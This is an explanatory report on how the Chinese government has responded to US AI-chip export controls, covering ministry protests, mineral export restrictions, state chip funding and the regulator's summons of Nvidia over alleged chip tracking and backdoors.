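# China's official response to chip export controls and foreign on-chip tracking

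## What are the US chip controls, and what does the Chinese government say about them?

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a licence before they export advanced AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to China. The Chinese government has opposed the controls from the start. It has protested through its ministries, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), restricted its own exports of minerals and put state money into a domestic chip industry. In 2025 it also summoned the American chip designer Nvidia to explain whether anyone could track its chips or switch them off from abroad. China's response matters beyond trade because an international agreement to limit or check the computing power used for AI would need China to accept it.

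Training a large AI model takes a vast number of simple multiplications, so developers need chips that carry out thousands of them at once. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them on machines that come mainly from American, Dutch and Japanese firms. Nearly every step uses some US technology, so the US government can restrict even chips that never pass through the United States.

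### What the rules restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. They required a licence to export high-performance chips, and computers containing them, to China. Equipment for Chinese factories that make advanced memory, or logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, also needed a licence, with a "presumption of denial" if the factory was Chinese-owned. Americans needed a licence even to help such factories with their work. The BIS announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), justified the rules by saying that China was using these chips to build weapons, plan military operations, run autonomous military systems and surveil its own citizens.

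The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the performance tests. The new tests covered the slower chips that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2022 limits. The licence requirement now also applied to Chinese companies abroad. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still applies to their subsidiaries wherever they operate, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

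The third round came on 2 December 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. BIS also put 136 Chinese organisations on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US goods.

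The US has also loosened the controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

### Who answers for China

Most protests come from the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which can also retaliate. It runs China's export controls, opens trade investigations and lists foreign companies for punishment. In August 2026, during a dispute with two other US agencies, MOFCOM and other departments used several of these tools at once. They tightened controls on drone parts exported to the United States, opened a national security investigation into imported office printers and put six US entities on a countermeasure list, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

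The Foreign Ministry speaks for the state at its regular press briefings. It does not control export licences, but it can announce sanctions on named foreign companies and people under a 2021 law against foreign sanctions. Three other bodies seldom comment on US rules but can restrict a chip company's business in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, cybersecurity and data, can summon firms and review the security of their products. The State Administration for Market Regulation enforces competition law and can investigate companies, fine them or delay their mergers. Customs officers check licences at the border and can stop shipments.

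### The first protest and the WTO complaint

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to the October 2022 rules within a day, calling them an abuse of trade measures meant to preserve American "technological hegemony", according to Reuters' *China says U.S. abusing trade measures with chip export controls* (2022).

MOFCOM followed with a more mixed response on 10 October, as *China strongly rebukes US' chip export controls* (Asia News Network, 2022) reports. BIS had just removed nine Chinese organisations from its Unverified List, which covers companies whose credentials US officials have been unable to check, and added 31 others. MOFCOM welcomed the removals as proof that the two sides could find solutions. It condemned the additions and the chip rules, arguing that both hurt US exporters as well as Chinese buyers. It demanded that Washington stop, but made no threat.

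On 12 December 2022, China formally challenged the controls by requesting consultations with the United States at the WTO, the first stage of a dispute there. The United States agreed to talk but maintained that the WTO has no right to judge national security measures. If consultations don't settle a dispute within 60 days, the complainant can normally ask for a panel to rule on it. As far as is publicly known, China has not done so.

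A Chinese victory at the WTO would have had little practical force. WTO rules contain an exception for a state's essential security interests, and governments disagree about how far a panel may review a state's use of it. Days before China filed its complaint, WTO panels had rejected the US security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs, and the US government refused to change them. The WTO's appeals body had also lacked judges since 2019 because the United States was blocking appointments, so a losing government could lodge an appeal that nobody would hear. The complaint did put China's position on record as a legal claim.

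### The remote-access rule of November 2026

For years Chinese companies could lawfully get around the chip controls by renting the chips instead of buying them. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network did not count as an export. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

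On 16 November 2026, BIS released an interim final rule targeting remote access to GPUs, and it took effect three days later. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule's two main parts.

The first applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, its flagship of 2022, is rated at a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 such chips. Linked data centres count as one, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several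 sites. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

The second part requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Qualifying buyers with US headquarters are exempt. BIS chose these five countries because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

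China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Foreign Ministry both responded to the rule on 17 November. MOFCOM accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, and asked for a return to consultation. It warned of countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to state news agency Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

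### The arguments and the US replies

Nearly every Chinese protest since 2022 has accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security too far. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning made the accusation in October 2022, according to the ministry's transcript. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) used almost the same words in October 2025 about new names on the Entity List. Chinese industry bodies repeat the phrase too. The carmakers' association used it the day after the December 2024 rule, in a statement translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2024).

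The US responds by citing the military uses it listed in 2022. That doesn't really answer the objection, because the same chip can train a chatbot or a targeting system, and a rule based on chip performance will block many civilian buyers. The dispute is over whether the military risk justifies blocking them. Beijing has a point here, since the H200 itself did not change in January 2026, when BIS relaxed the controls and stopped presuming it would refuse export licenses for the chip.

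Beijing also accuses the United States of abusing export controls to hold back Chinese industry. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it supports the worldwide adoption of American technology "for legitimate commercial purposes". But the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the policy as an effort to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power they need for frontier AI models "for military and civilian purposes", which is fairly close to Beijing's allegation.

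The Chinese government uses the term "long-arm jurisdiction" for extraterritorial controls, which are rules one state uses to regulate trade between parties in other countries. The term accurately describes the US controls. The 2022 rules already covered some chips made abroad with US technology, and the 2026 rule can require a licence for a shipment from Singapore to a data centre in Malaysia. BIS answers that its existing restrictions would otherwise be easy to circumvent through third countries, and in 2022 it pointed out that it had consulted allies beforehand. China has since weakened its position by writing extraterritorial clauses into its own mineral controls.

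MOFCOM also warns of harm to global supply chains, though it did not quantify the damage in its 2022, 2023 or 2026 protests. In 2022, BIS took the risk seriously enough to issue a temporary general licence that let some manufacturing in China continue for customers elsewhere. MOFCOM stressed the losses of American chip firms in 2022 and 2023, as if to win their support, but dropped the point in November 2026.

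In 2026, MOFCOM also accused Washington of departing from the "important consensus" between the two heads of state, a claim it had not made in its protests of October 2022 and October 2023. It is hard to tell from outside whether the new rule broke a promise. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the results of the earlier 2026 meetings: bodies to manage trade and investment, a framework for tariff cuts, better communication on AI risks, and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027. None of these is a pledge to leave chip controls alone, although the original 2025 truce did include a US pause on a different export rule, covering affiliates of listed companies. BIS did not mention the truce when it announced the new rule.

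### When a protest carries a threat

The complaints have changed so little that the more informative part of a MOFCOM statement is usually its last sentence.

| MOFCOM statement | US step | Threat | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2022 | First chip controls | None | WTO complaint two months later |
| 18 October 2023 | Tighter chip controls | "Necessary measures" | Permits for graphite exports two days later, with no official link |
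| 2 December 2024 | Equipment, memory, 136 listings | Firm action to protect Chinese businesses | Ban on key mineral exports to the US the next day |
| 4 June 2026 | Closing of chip "loopholes" | None | No known countermeasure |
| 17 November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Countermeasures if the US persists | None by 25 November |

China first promised "necessary measures" in this series of statements in October 2023, according to Xinhua's *Beijing opposes US curbs on semiconductors to China* (2023). In December 2024, MOFCOM pledged firm action, as Zhong (2024) reported in China Daily, and within a day it restricted mineral exports to the United States through *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024). But officials do not make this threat every time. In June 2026, the spokesperson He Yongqian repeated the familiar complaints and only urged Washington to correct itself, according to Xinhua's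 *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

In 2023 MOFCOM promised to protect China's "legitimate rights and interests". In November 2026 it used a graver formula, "national sovereignty, security and development interests", and spoke openly of countermeasures. It softened the threat by making the countermeasures conditional on what Washington did next. The statement came two days before Xi Jinping was due to host Donald Trump in Shenzhen. MOFCOM had already promised "further countermeasures" in August if the United States brought in new restrictions, but it responded to the remote-access rule, which was a new restriction, with a second warning.

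A week later MOFCOM extended its pause on the 2024 mineral ban, though it could have retaliated by letting the pause lapse. The Straits Times quoted Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the ministry, as saying that China was showing "some patience" while different US agencies sorted out what they wanted, and that its response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies. That harm may take a while to show, because data centres already serving Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get their licences, about a month after the current truce ends.

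## What has China done in return, abroad and at home?

Abroad, China has retaliated mainly by restricting mineral exports. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in radio chips, according to Space Daily's *China produces about 99 percent of the world's raw gallium* (2026). It also refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, a few of which are hard to replace in the powerful magnets inside electric cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. At home, the government has funded a chip industry that it hopes can do without American suppliers.

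### Licences, then a ban

On 3 July 2023, MOFCOM and the customs administration announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need a licence from 1 August. The rule covers the two metals and compounds such as gallium arsenide (International Energy Agency, *Announcement on the Implementation of Export Control of Items Related to Gallium*). It applies to every destination and names no country, but the law firm Winston & Strawn thought it "calculated to respond" to US and allied chip controls (*China Places Export Controls on Raw Materials Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, 2023). The timing fits, since the Dutch government had published its own limits on chipmaking equipment three days earlier.

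China began requiring export licenses for some graphite products in December 2023, after the second round of US chip controls. It added antimony, a metal used in ammunition and flame retardants, in September 2024. The antimony rule also covered technology for smelting antimony and making synthetic diamond, according to Thomson Reuters' *China implements new export controls on antimony and superhard materials*.

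Notice 46 (also translated as Announcement 46) was the first of these measures aimed at a single country. MOFCOM issued it on 3 December 2024, a day after the third US round. It prohibits the export of any dual-use item, meaning one with both civilian and military uses, to US military users or for military purposes. It also bars exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle", which leaves room for exceptions, and requires stricter checks on buyers of graphite. Anyone, in any country, who passes such goods of Chinese origin on to Americans may face legal action under the notice. According to Thomson Reuters, China's earlier export rules had no re-export ban this broad.

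### Rare earths and the tariff war

China imposed its next controls in response to tariffs. In February 2025, after President Trump's first new tariff on Chinese goods, MOFCOM began requiring export licences for tungsten and four other metals. On 4 April, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, it added seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. In *China Imposes Export Controls on Medium and Heavy Rare Earth Materials*, Sopcisak (2025) stressed that this was a restriction and not a ban, so its effect would depend on how many licences MOFCOM approved.

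Chipmakers were still exposed because their equipment uses dysprosium and yttrium. Dysprosium keeps magnets strong at high temperatures in lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Yttrium compounds protect the chambers of etching machines from corrosive gas. The newsletter Geopolitechs describes these uses. It also cites South Korean press reports that Chinese officials wrote to Korean manufacturers after the April controls, telling them to stop supplying the US military and its contractors with equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths.

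### The package of 9 October 2025

On 29 September 2025, the US Commerce Department extended its Entity List restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies. MOFCOM said this "Affiliates Rule" affected thousands of Chinese companies. Ten days later, MOFCOM published six notices covering five more rare earths, equipment and technology for processing rare earths, superhard materials, and lithium batteries and some of their ingredients.

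A MOFCOM spokesman presented the package as a response to both the Affiliates Rule and the diversion of Chinese materials to foreign militaries, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). Much of the package copied American rules. Chinese citizens would need permission to help foreign rare-earth plants, just as Americans need it to help advanced Chinese chip factories, and MOFCOM adopted a 50% ownership rule of its own.

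The most far-reaching part was *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), which applied to goods made outside China. A foreign company would need a licence from the ministry to ship a listed product between two foreign countries if certain Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of its value. The list included magnets containing samarium, terbium or dysprosium, and any parts or modules built with those magnets. It also included sputtering targets, the blocks of metal that factories use to deposit thin films onto chips.

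Suppose a Japanese firm puts $6 worth of Chinese dysprosium into a magnet, and a German firm builds that magnet into a $2,000 motor for a chipmaking machine. The dysprosium is 0.3% of the motor's value, three times the 0.1% threshold, so the German firm needs Beijing's permission to sell the motor to a Dutch customer. If the customer then fits it into a $20 million machine with no other Chinese rare earths, the share drops to 0.00003% and the machine falls below the threshold. A spare motor would still need a licence, because the threshold applies to each item that can be used independently. A separate test, with no minimum value, covered listed goods that foreign plants made with Chinese rare-earth technology.

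According to the Gansu provincial government's *China defends rare earth export controls*, US rules of this kind usually start at 10% or 25% of a product's value, though MOFCOM pointed out that some start at zero. A source cited by Geopolitechs said that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, was lobbying the Dutch and US governments for alternatives.

Under Notice 61, MOFCOM would in principle refuse exports to foreign militaries, to listed companies and their subsidiaries, and for weapons of mass destruction. It would decide case by case on materials for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, and the equipment to produce either, and on exports for research on AI "with potential military uses". The US government set the same 14-nanometre threshold in 2022.

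Case-by-case review is milder than refusal, but it would have let Chinese officials decide which foreign chipmakers got supplies. It could also have given those officials access to commercial secrets. Gracelin Baskaran of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warned that companies might have to disclose customer details and technical specifications, according to Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements*. China's Ministry of Commerce responded to such fears by saying that the controls were "not a ban on exports" and that any compliant civilian application could be approved.

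### The truce, and what is in force in December 2026

Trump responded by threatening an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. He and Xi Jinping then agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. According to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026), Trump lowered tariffs in exchange for Chinese action on fentanyl ingredients, soybean purchases and a pause in rare-earth controls. The United States also paused the Affiliates Rule. China suspended the October package in early November 2025, so the controls on foreign-made goods, which were due to start on 1 December, have never taken effect.

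The pauses were to last about a year. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had agreed to extend the truce to 10 January 2027. On 9 November, China extended its suspension of the October package to the same date. On 24 November, China extended the pause on the second clause of Notice 46 to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

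| Measure | Legal form | US step it followed | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium, August 2023 | Licence for all destinations | Chip controls of October 2022 | In force |
| Notice 46, first clause, December 2024 | Ban on dual-use exports to US military users and for military uses | Chip controls of 2 December 2024 | In force |
| Notice 46, second clause | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | Same | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
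| Seven rare earths, April 2025 | Licence for all destinations | Tariffs | In force |
| Package of 9 October 2025 | Licences, some extraterritorial | Affiliates Rule | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

The suspensions therefore leave China with most of its powers over these minerals. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a US policy institute, said the November decision extended the pause on "US-specific restrictions" but left the general licensing system intact, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The day after that decision, the US government announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. If the two countries do not extend the truce again, the October package will take effect on 11 January, according to the trade-policy tracker Global Trade Alert.

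### What happened to exports and prices

Gallium buyers rushed to stock up before the 2023 licensing rules took effect. Global Times, citing customs data, reported that China exported 7.58 tons of gallium products that July, nearly five times as much as in June. It exported none in August, when officials were still reviewing licence applications. Exports to some countries later resumed, but Chinese customs recorded no shipments of gallium or germanium metal to the United States in the first ten months of 2024. For those two metals, the December ban mostly formalized a halt that licensing had already caused.

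Antimony exports also fell and prices rose before the ban. China's total exports of antimony products fell by 97% between September and October 2024, once licensing began. By late November, the European price had more than tripled since January, to about $39,000 a ton.

China's rare-earth licensing requirement of April 2025 did the most damage. China exported 1,238 tons of rare-earth magnets in May, about three-quarters less than a year earlier, and the price of dysprosium in Europe roughly tripled within a month. Shortages threatened production at US and European car factories. At talks with the US in London, China agreed to speed up licensing, and exports recovered to 3,188 tons in June.

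China has continued to use the licensing system during the truce, including against other countries. In February 2026, MOFCOM put 20 Japanese entities on a watch list because it could not verify how they used dual-use goods. In June, China resumed gallium exports to Japan after a four-month halt (Nurmamat, 2026, *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension*).

### Did the mineral controls win concessions on chips?

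China's export restrictions won no visible concessions at first. The United States tightened its chip controls less than three months after the gallium licences took effect in 2023. In January 2025, six weeks after Notice 46, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which the Trump administration later dropped for its own reasons.

Rare earths gave China more leverage. In May 2025, the US government stopped American firms from selling chip-design software to China, then lifted that restriction in July as part of the London deal. Also in July, it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip made less powerful to comply with US rules, after blocking them in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly tied the H20 decision to the agreement on magnets. In November, the US made a third concession by pausing the Affiliates Rule, this time plainly in exchange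 for China easing its own controls.

But all three restrictions were new, and two were only weeks old when Washington gave them up, so China was getting back what it had just lost. According to Geopolitechs, Bessent reportedly offered during the talks to add no new technology restrictions but refused to lift existing ones. The Affiliates Rule came two weeks after talks in Madrid and made even that promise look doubtful.

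The best evidence for a larger concession is Trump's decision to allow sales to China of the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip. He announced it in December 2025, less than six weeks after Busan, and the formal rule followed in January. Fear of another rare-earth cutoff may have contributed to the decision, but so may Nvidia's hard lobbying and the 25% of sales revenue that the US government was to receive.

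The US still restricts exports of the best chips and chipmaking equipment, and it added the remote-access rule in November 2026, during the truce. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen but left the dispute over AI chips unresolved, Ng reported. China has used its leverage over minerals effectively to make Washington withdraw new restrictions, but has had much less success in getting older ones removed. The remote-access rule suggests that this leverage does not reliably deter further restrictions either.

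### Big Fund III

China's domestic response, state investment in the chip industry, began before the chip controls. In 2014 the government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, to buy stakes in Chinese chip companies. The first phase raised about 139 billion yuan and the second, in 2019, about 204 billion. Big Fund III, registered in May 2024, has capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion at the time), roughly as much as the first two phases together.

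The fund has 19 shareholders, all tied to the state. The Ministry of Finance is the largest, with about 17%, followed by an arm of the China Development Bank with about 10% and a Shanghai government investor with about 9%. Six big state-owned banks, which had not invested in the earlier phases, together hold about a third. The fund is due to run for 15 years, compared with ten for its predecessors. The longer term suits investment in factories and machines that take a long time to pay off.

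By January 2025, Big Fund III had committed about two-thirds of its capital to three other funds, with 93 billion and 71 billion yuan going to two chip investment funds and 60 billion to a national AI fund. Much less is known about where those funds have invested the money. One of the first known deals, in September 2025, was an investment of up to 450 million yuan in a subsidiary of the toolmaker Piotech. The subsidiary makes machines that bond wafers and chips together, a step in stacking memory.

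A larger Big Fund deal came in June 2026, when the fund became the third-largest shareholder of SMIC, China's biggest contract chipmaker. *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, 2026) reports that SMIC issued shares worth 40.6 billion yuan ($6 billion) to the fund and four other investors in exchange for their 49% of a Beijing subsidiary. The deal should not count as new spending by Big Fund III, because the investors swapped one stake for another and the fund's stake appears to belong to its first phase.

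Other state investors are adding money. In July 2026, the state-owned insurer China Life was preparing a $737 million chip fund in response to official calls for "patient" capital, according to *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (Feng, 2026).

### What Chinese chipmakers still lack

SMIC has already gone past the 14-nanometre line that the US controls were meant to hold. In 2023 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone and found a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made. (MOFCOM put TechInsights on its list of unreliable foreign entities on the same day as the October 2025 package.)

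Making such chips cheaply and in large numbers is harder. Only ASML sells the best lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips. SMIC is also short of capacity, and a consultant quoted by Cao saw the purchase of the Beijing subsidiary as a way to address this. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, which produced the light but had not yet made a working chip.

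High-bandwidth memory is another weak point. Three foreign companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate production, and Chinese memory makers entered the field years later. According to Geopolitechs, TechInsights examined Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor popular in Chinese data centres, in 2024 and found components from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. A Chinese-branded chip could therefore still depend on the suppliers that the controls were supposed to cut off.

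### Did the controls speed up self-reliance?

China wanted its own chip industry before October 2022. It had aimed to meet 40% of its chip needs by 2020 and 70% by 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund*. Even the timing of Big Fund III looks routine, since the three phases began at five-year intervals. On this view, the US controls strengthened Beijing's case for a policy it was already funding.

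That policy was not going well. The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China made only about 16% of the chips the country bought in 2020. Foreign companies owned many of those factories. The trouble was partly money, but domestic suppliers also had few demanding customers to learn from, because Chinese chipmakers preferred proven foreign machines and Chinese AI developers preferred Nvidia. The chip controls changed this by making foreign supply unreliable. A factory that could lose access to American tools had a reason to test Chinese ones, even if they were worse.

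The controls therefore probably sped up the effort to replace foreign suppliers, mostly by creating customers for Chinese ones. It is less clear that they sped up advanced chipmaking, because they also denied China the machines that would have made it easier. Nobody knows how far SMIC would have got by now with free access to ASML's best equipment.

After Washington reopened sales of the H20 during the 2025 thaw, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. This is some evidence that the goal no longer depends on American pressure.

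## Why did China's internet regulator summon Nvidia over chip tracking?

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain whether anyone could track its H20 chips or shut them down remotely. Washington had let the company resume H20 sales to China only about two weeks earlier. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) describes the case as unusual because the CAC acted mainly in response to a tracking requirement that the United States was still considering.

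### From a tracking bill to a summons

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a version in the House. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification for export-controlled AI chips, which means checking that a chip is where its exporter says it is. The sponsors wanted to catch smugglers. Foster, a trained physicist, said at the time that "we have the technical tools" to do so (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*).

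The bill made no progress that summer, but the White House took up the idea. Its AI Action Plan, published in July, recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" to make sure advanced chips were not in "countries of concern".

Nvidia launched the H20 in 2023 (Qian, 2025, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*). When Washington lifted its three-month block on the chip in July 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang announced the news in Beijing, and the company ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from TSMC, according to a Reuters report cited in DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有"后门"漏洞*.

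Many people in China were suspicious of the offer because Bessent and Lutnick had publicly described the H20 as an outdated chip whose sale could slow Huawei's growth. MOFCOM denied that China had asked for the chip. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned on social media that foreign chips might contain backdoors, or hidden means of access. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems instead. The CAC summoned Nvidia ten days later.

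### What the CAC alleged

The CAC said in its notice that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems. It said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips, and that unnamed US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had "mature tracking and location and remote shutdown technologies", as translated in Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible 'Security Risks' of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). The CAC told Nvidia to explain the H20's "backdoor security risks" and submit supporting documents.

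Neither ground is evidence about the H20. A bill to require tracking suggests, if anything, that its sponsors thought the chips were not yet being tracked. The experts might have had real knowledge, but nobody can check their claim without knowing who they were or which chip they examined. As far as is known, the CAC has never published technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20 or announced what it concluded from Nvidia's answers.

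The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Each lets regulators summon a company when they discover a significant risk, and a summons is not itself a penalty. If Nvidia had refused to fix a security defect, the fine would have been at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a trivial sum for the company.

A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious than a summons. In March 2023 the CAC opened one into Micron, the American memory maker, and seven weeks later ruled that the company had failed. Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying Micron's products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of them. Nvidia was not under formal review when the CAC summoned it, but Chinese buyers knew what had happened to Micron.

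Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. It did not say whether anyone could locate them.

### How a server can locate a chip

The most widely discussed method of location verification uses the time a signal takes to travel. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its built-in secret key and sends it back, which proves that this particular chip answered. The server measures how long the exchange took.

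Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the chip's reply reaches the server after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 5 × 200 = 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays.

Suppose an exporter has licensed a chip for a data centre in Malaysia, and the server checking its location is just across the border in Singapore. The nearest part of mainland China is nearly 2,000 km away, so a signal would need about 20 milliseconds to get there and back. A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in China. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer because that would require a faster signal.

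The method has limits. A slow reply may only mean that the network is congested, and an offline chip does not reply at all, so inspectors would still have to find out why. Anyone who extracted the secret key could use another computer to reply for the chip. The method also works poorly near borders. Shenzhen and Hong Kong are so close that ordinary network delays would hide the difference in delay between them.

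### Tracking, backdoors and remote shutdown

In its notice, the CAC treated locating a chip, accessing it secretly and shutting it down as one danger, though they are technically separate. The delay test shows roughly where a chip is, but not what work it is doing, and an exporter can run it with the owner's knowledge.

A backdoor is secret by definition and might let an outsider copy data or change what a chip does. It would be useful even to a spy who already knew the chip's exact location. Remote shutdown is a separate capability that requires either a command the chip is built to obey or a permit it must renew to keep working, and measuring a delay provides neither. A shutdown feature need not be secret, since a seller could disclose it in the contract.

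The CAC still had some reason to worry that tracking could be a first step toward other functions. A chip that must regularly contact an American company's server has an open channel to that company. If the company also writes the chip's low-level software, it could use an update to add functions the buyer never agreed to. Chinese officials would have to trust the company not to do this and the US government not to force it to.

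Later evidence supports the CAC's concern about location tracking, the mildest of its three concerns. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers could install to monitor their chips, and confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country the chips were in. Reuters reported that it would do this by measuring delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. No comparable evidence has emerged of a backdoor or a remote shutdown feature in the H20.

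### What happened to Nvidia's sales

Within two weeks of the summons, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20. The notices most strongly discouraged using it for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China.

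By then, a second regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, was also investigating Nvidia. On 15 September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antimonopoly law. The case concerned the conditions on which China had approved Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. The regulator gave no details of the violation and said it would investigate further. It had opened the case a week after the US chip controls of December 2024, and it announced the finding during US-China trade talks in Madrid.

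The large H20 orders never came. Nvidia had expected to sell hundreds of thousands of the chips, but it reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

Trump then offered China the H200, and Beijing restricted that too. Every purchase needs approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, according to the Tom's Hardware article *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By May 2026 the United States had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but almost none of the chips had arrived by mid-July. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero.

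ByteDance and Tencent received the first sizeable deliveries in August, roughly 10,000 H200s each. The US licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000, but Chinese regulators wanted most of those kept off the mainland and directed buyers to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

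Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market in late October, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that US rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers them, it will still have a substantial business in China, though one that depends on weaker chips.

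The Chinese government has said little about its own restrictions. When a reporter asked on 9 November about the chips in Hong Kong, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China's position was consistent and referred the question to the "competent authorities", according to *外媒称60万块英伟达高级芯片即将被送往中国大陆，外交部回应* (孟, 2026).

### Why did the CAC act?

The official explanation is security, which is more credible than the thin evidence in the notice suggests. American officials were proposing to track chips, and China's intelligence ministry had warned about backdoors before the CAC did. The August notices were also strictest about government work, where a backdoor would do the most harm.

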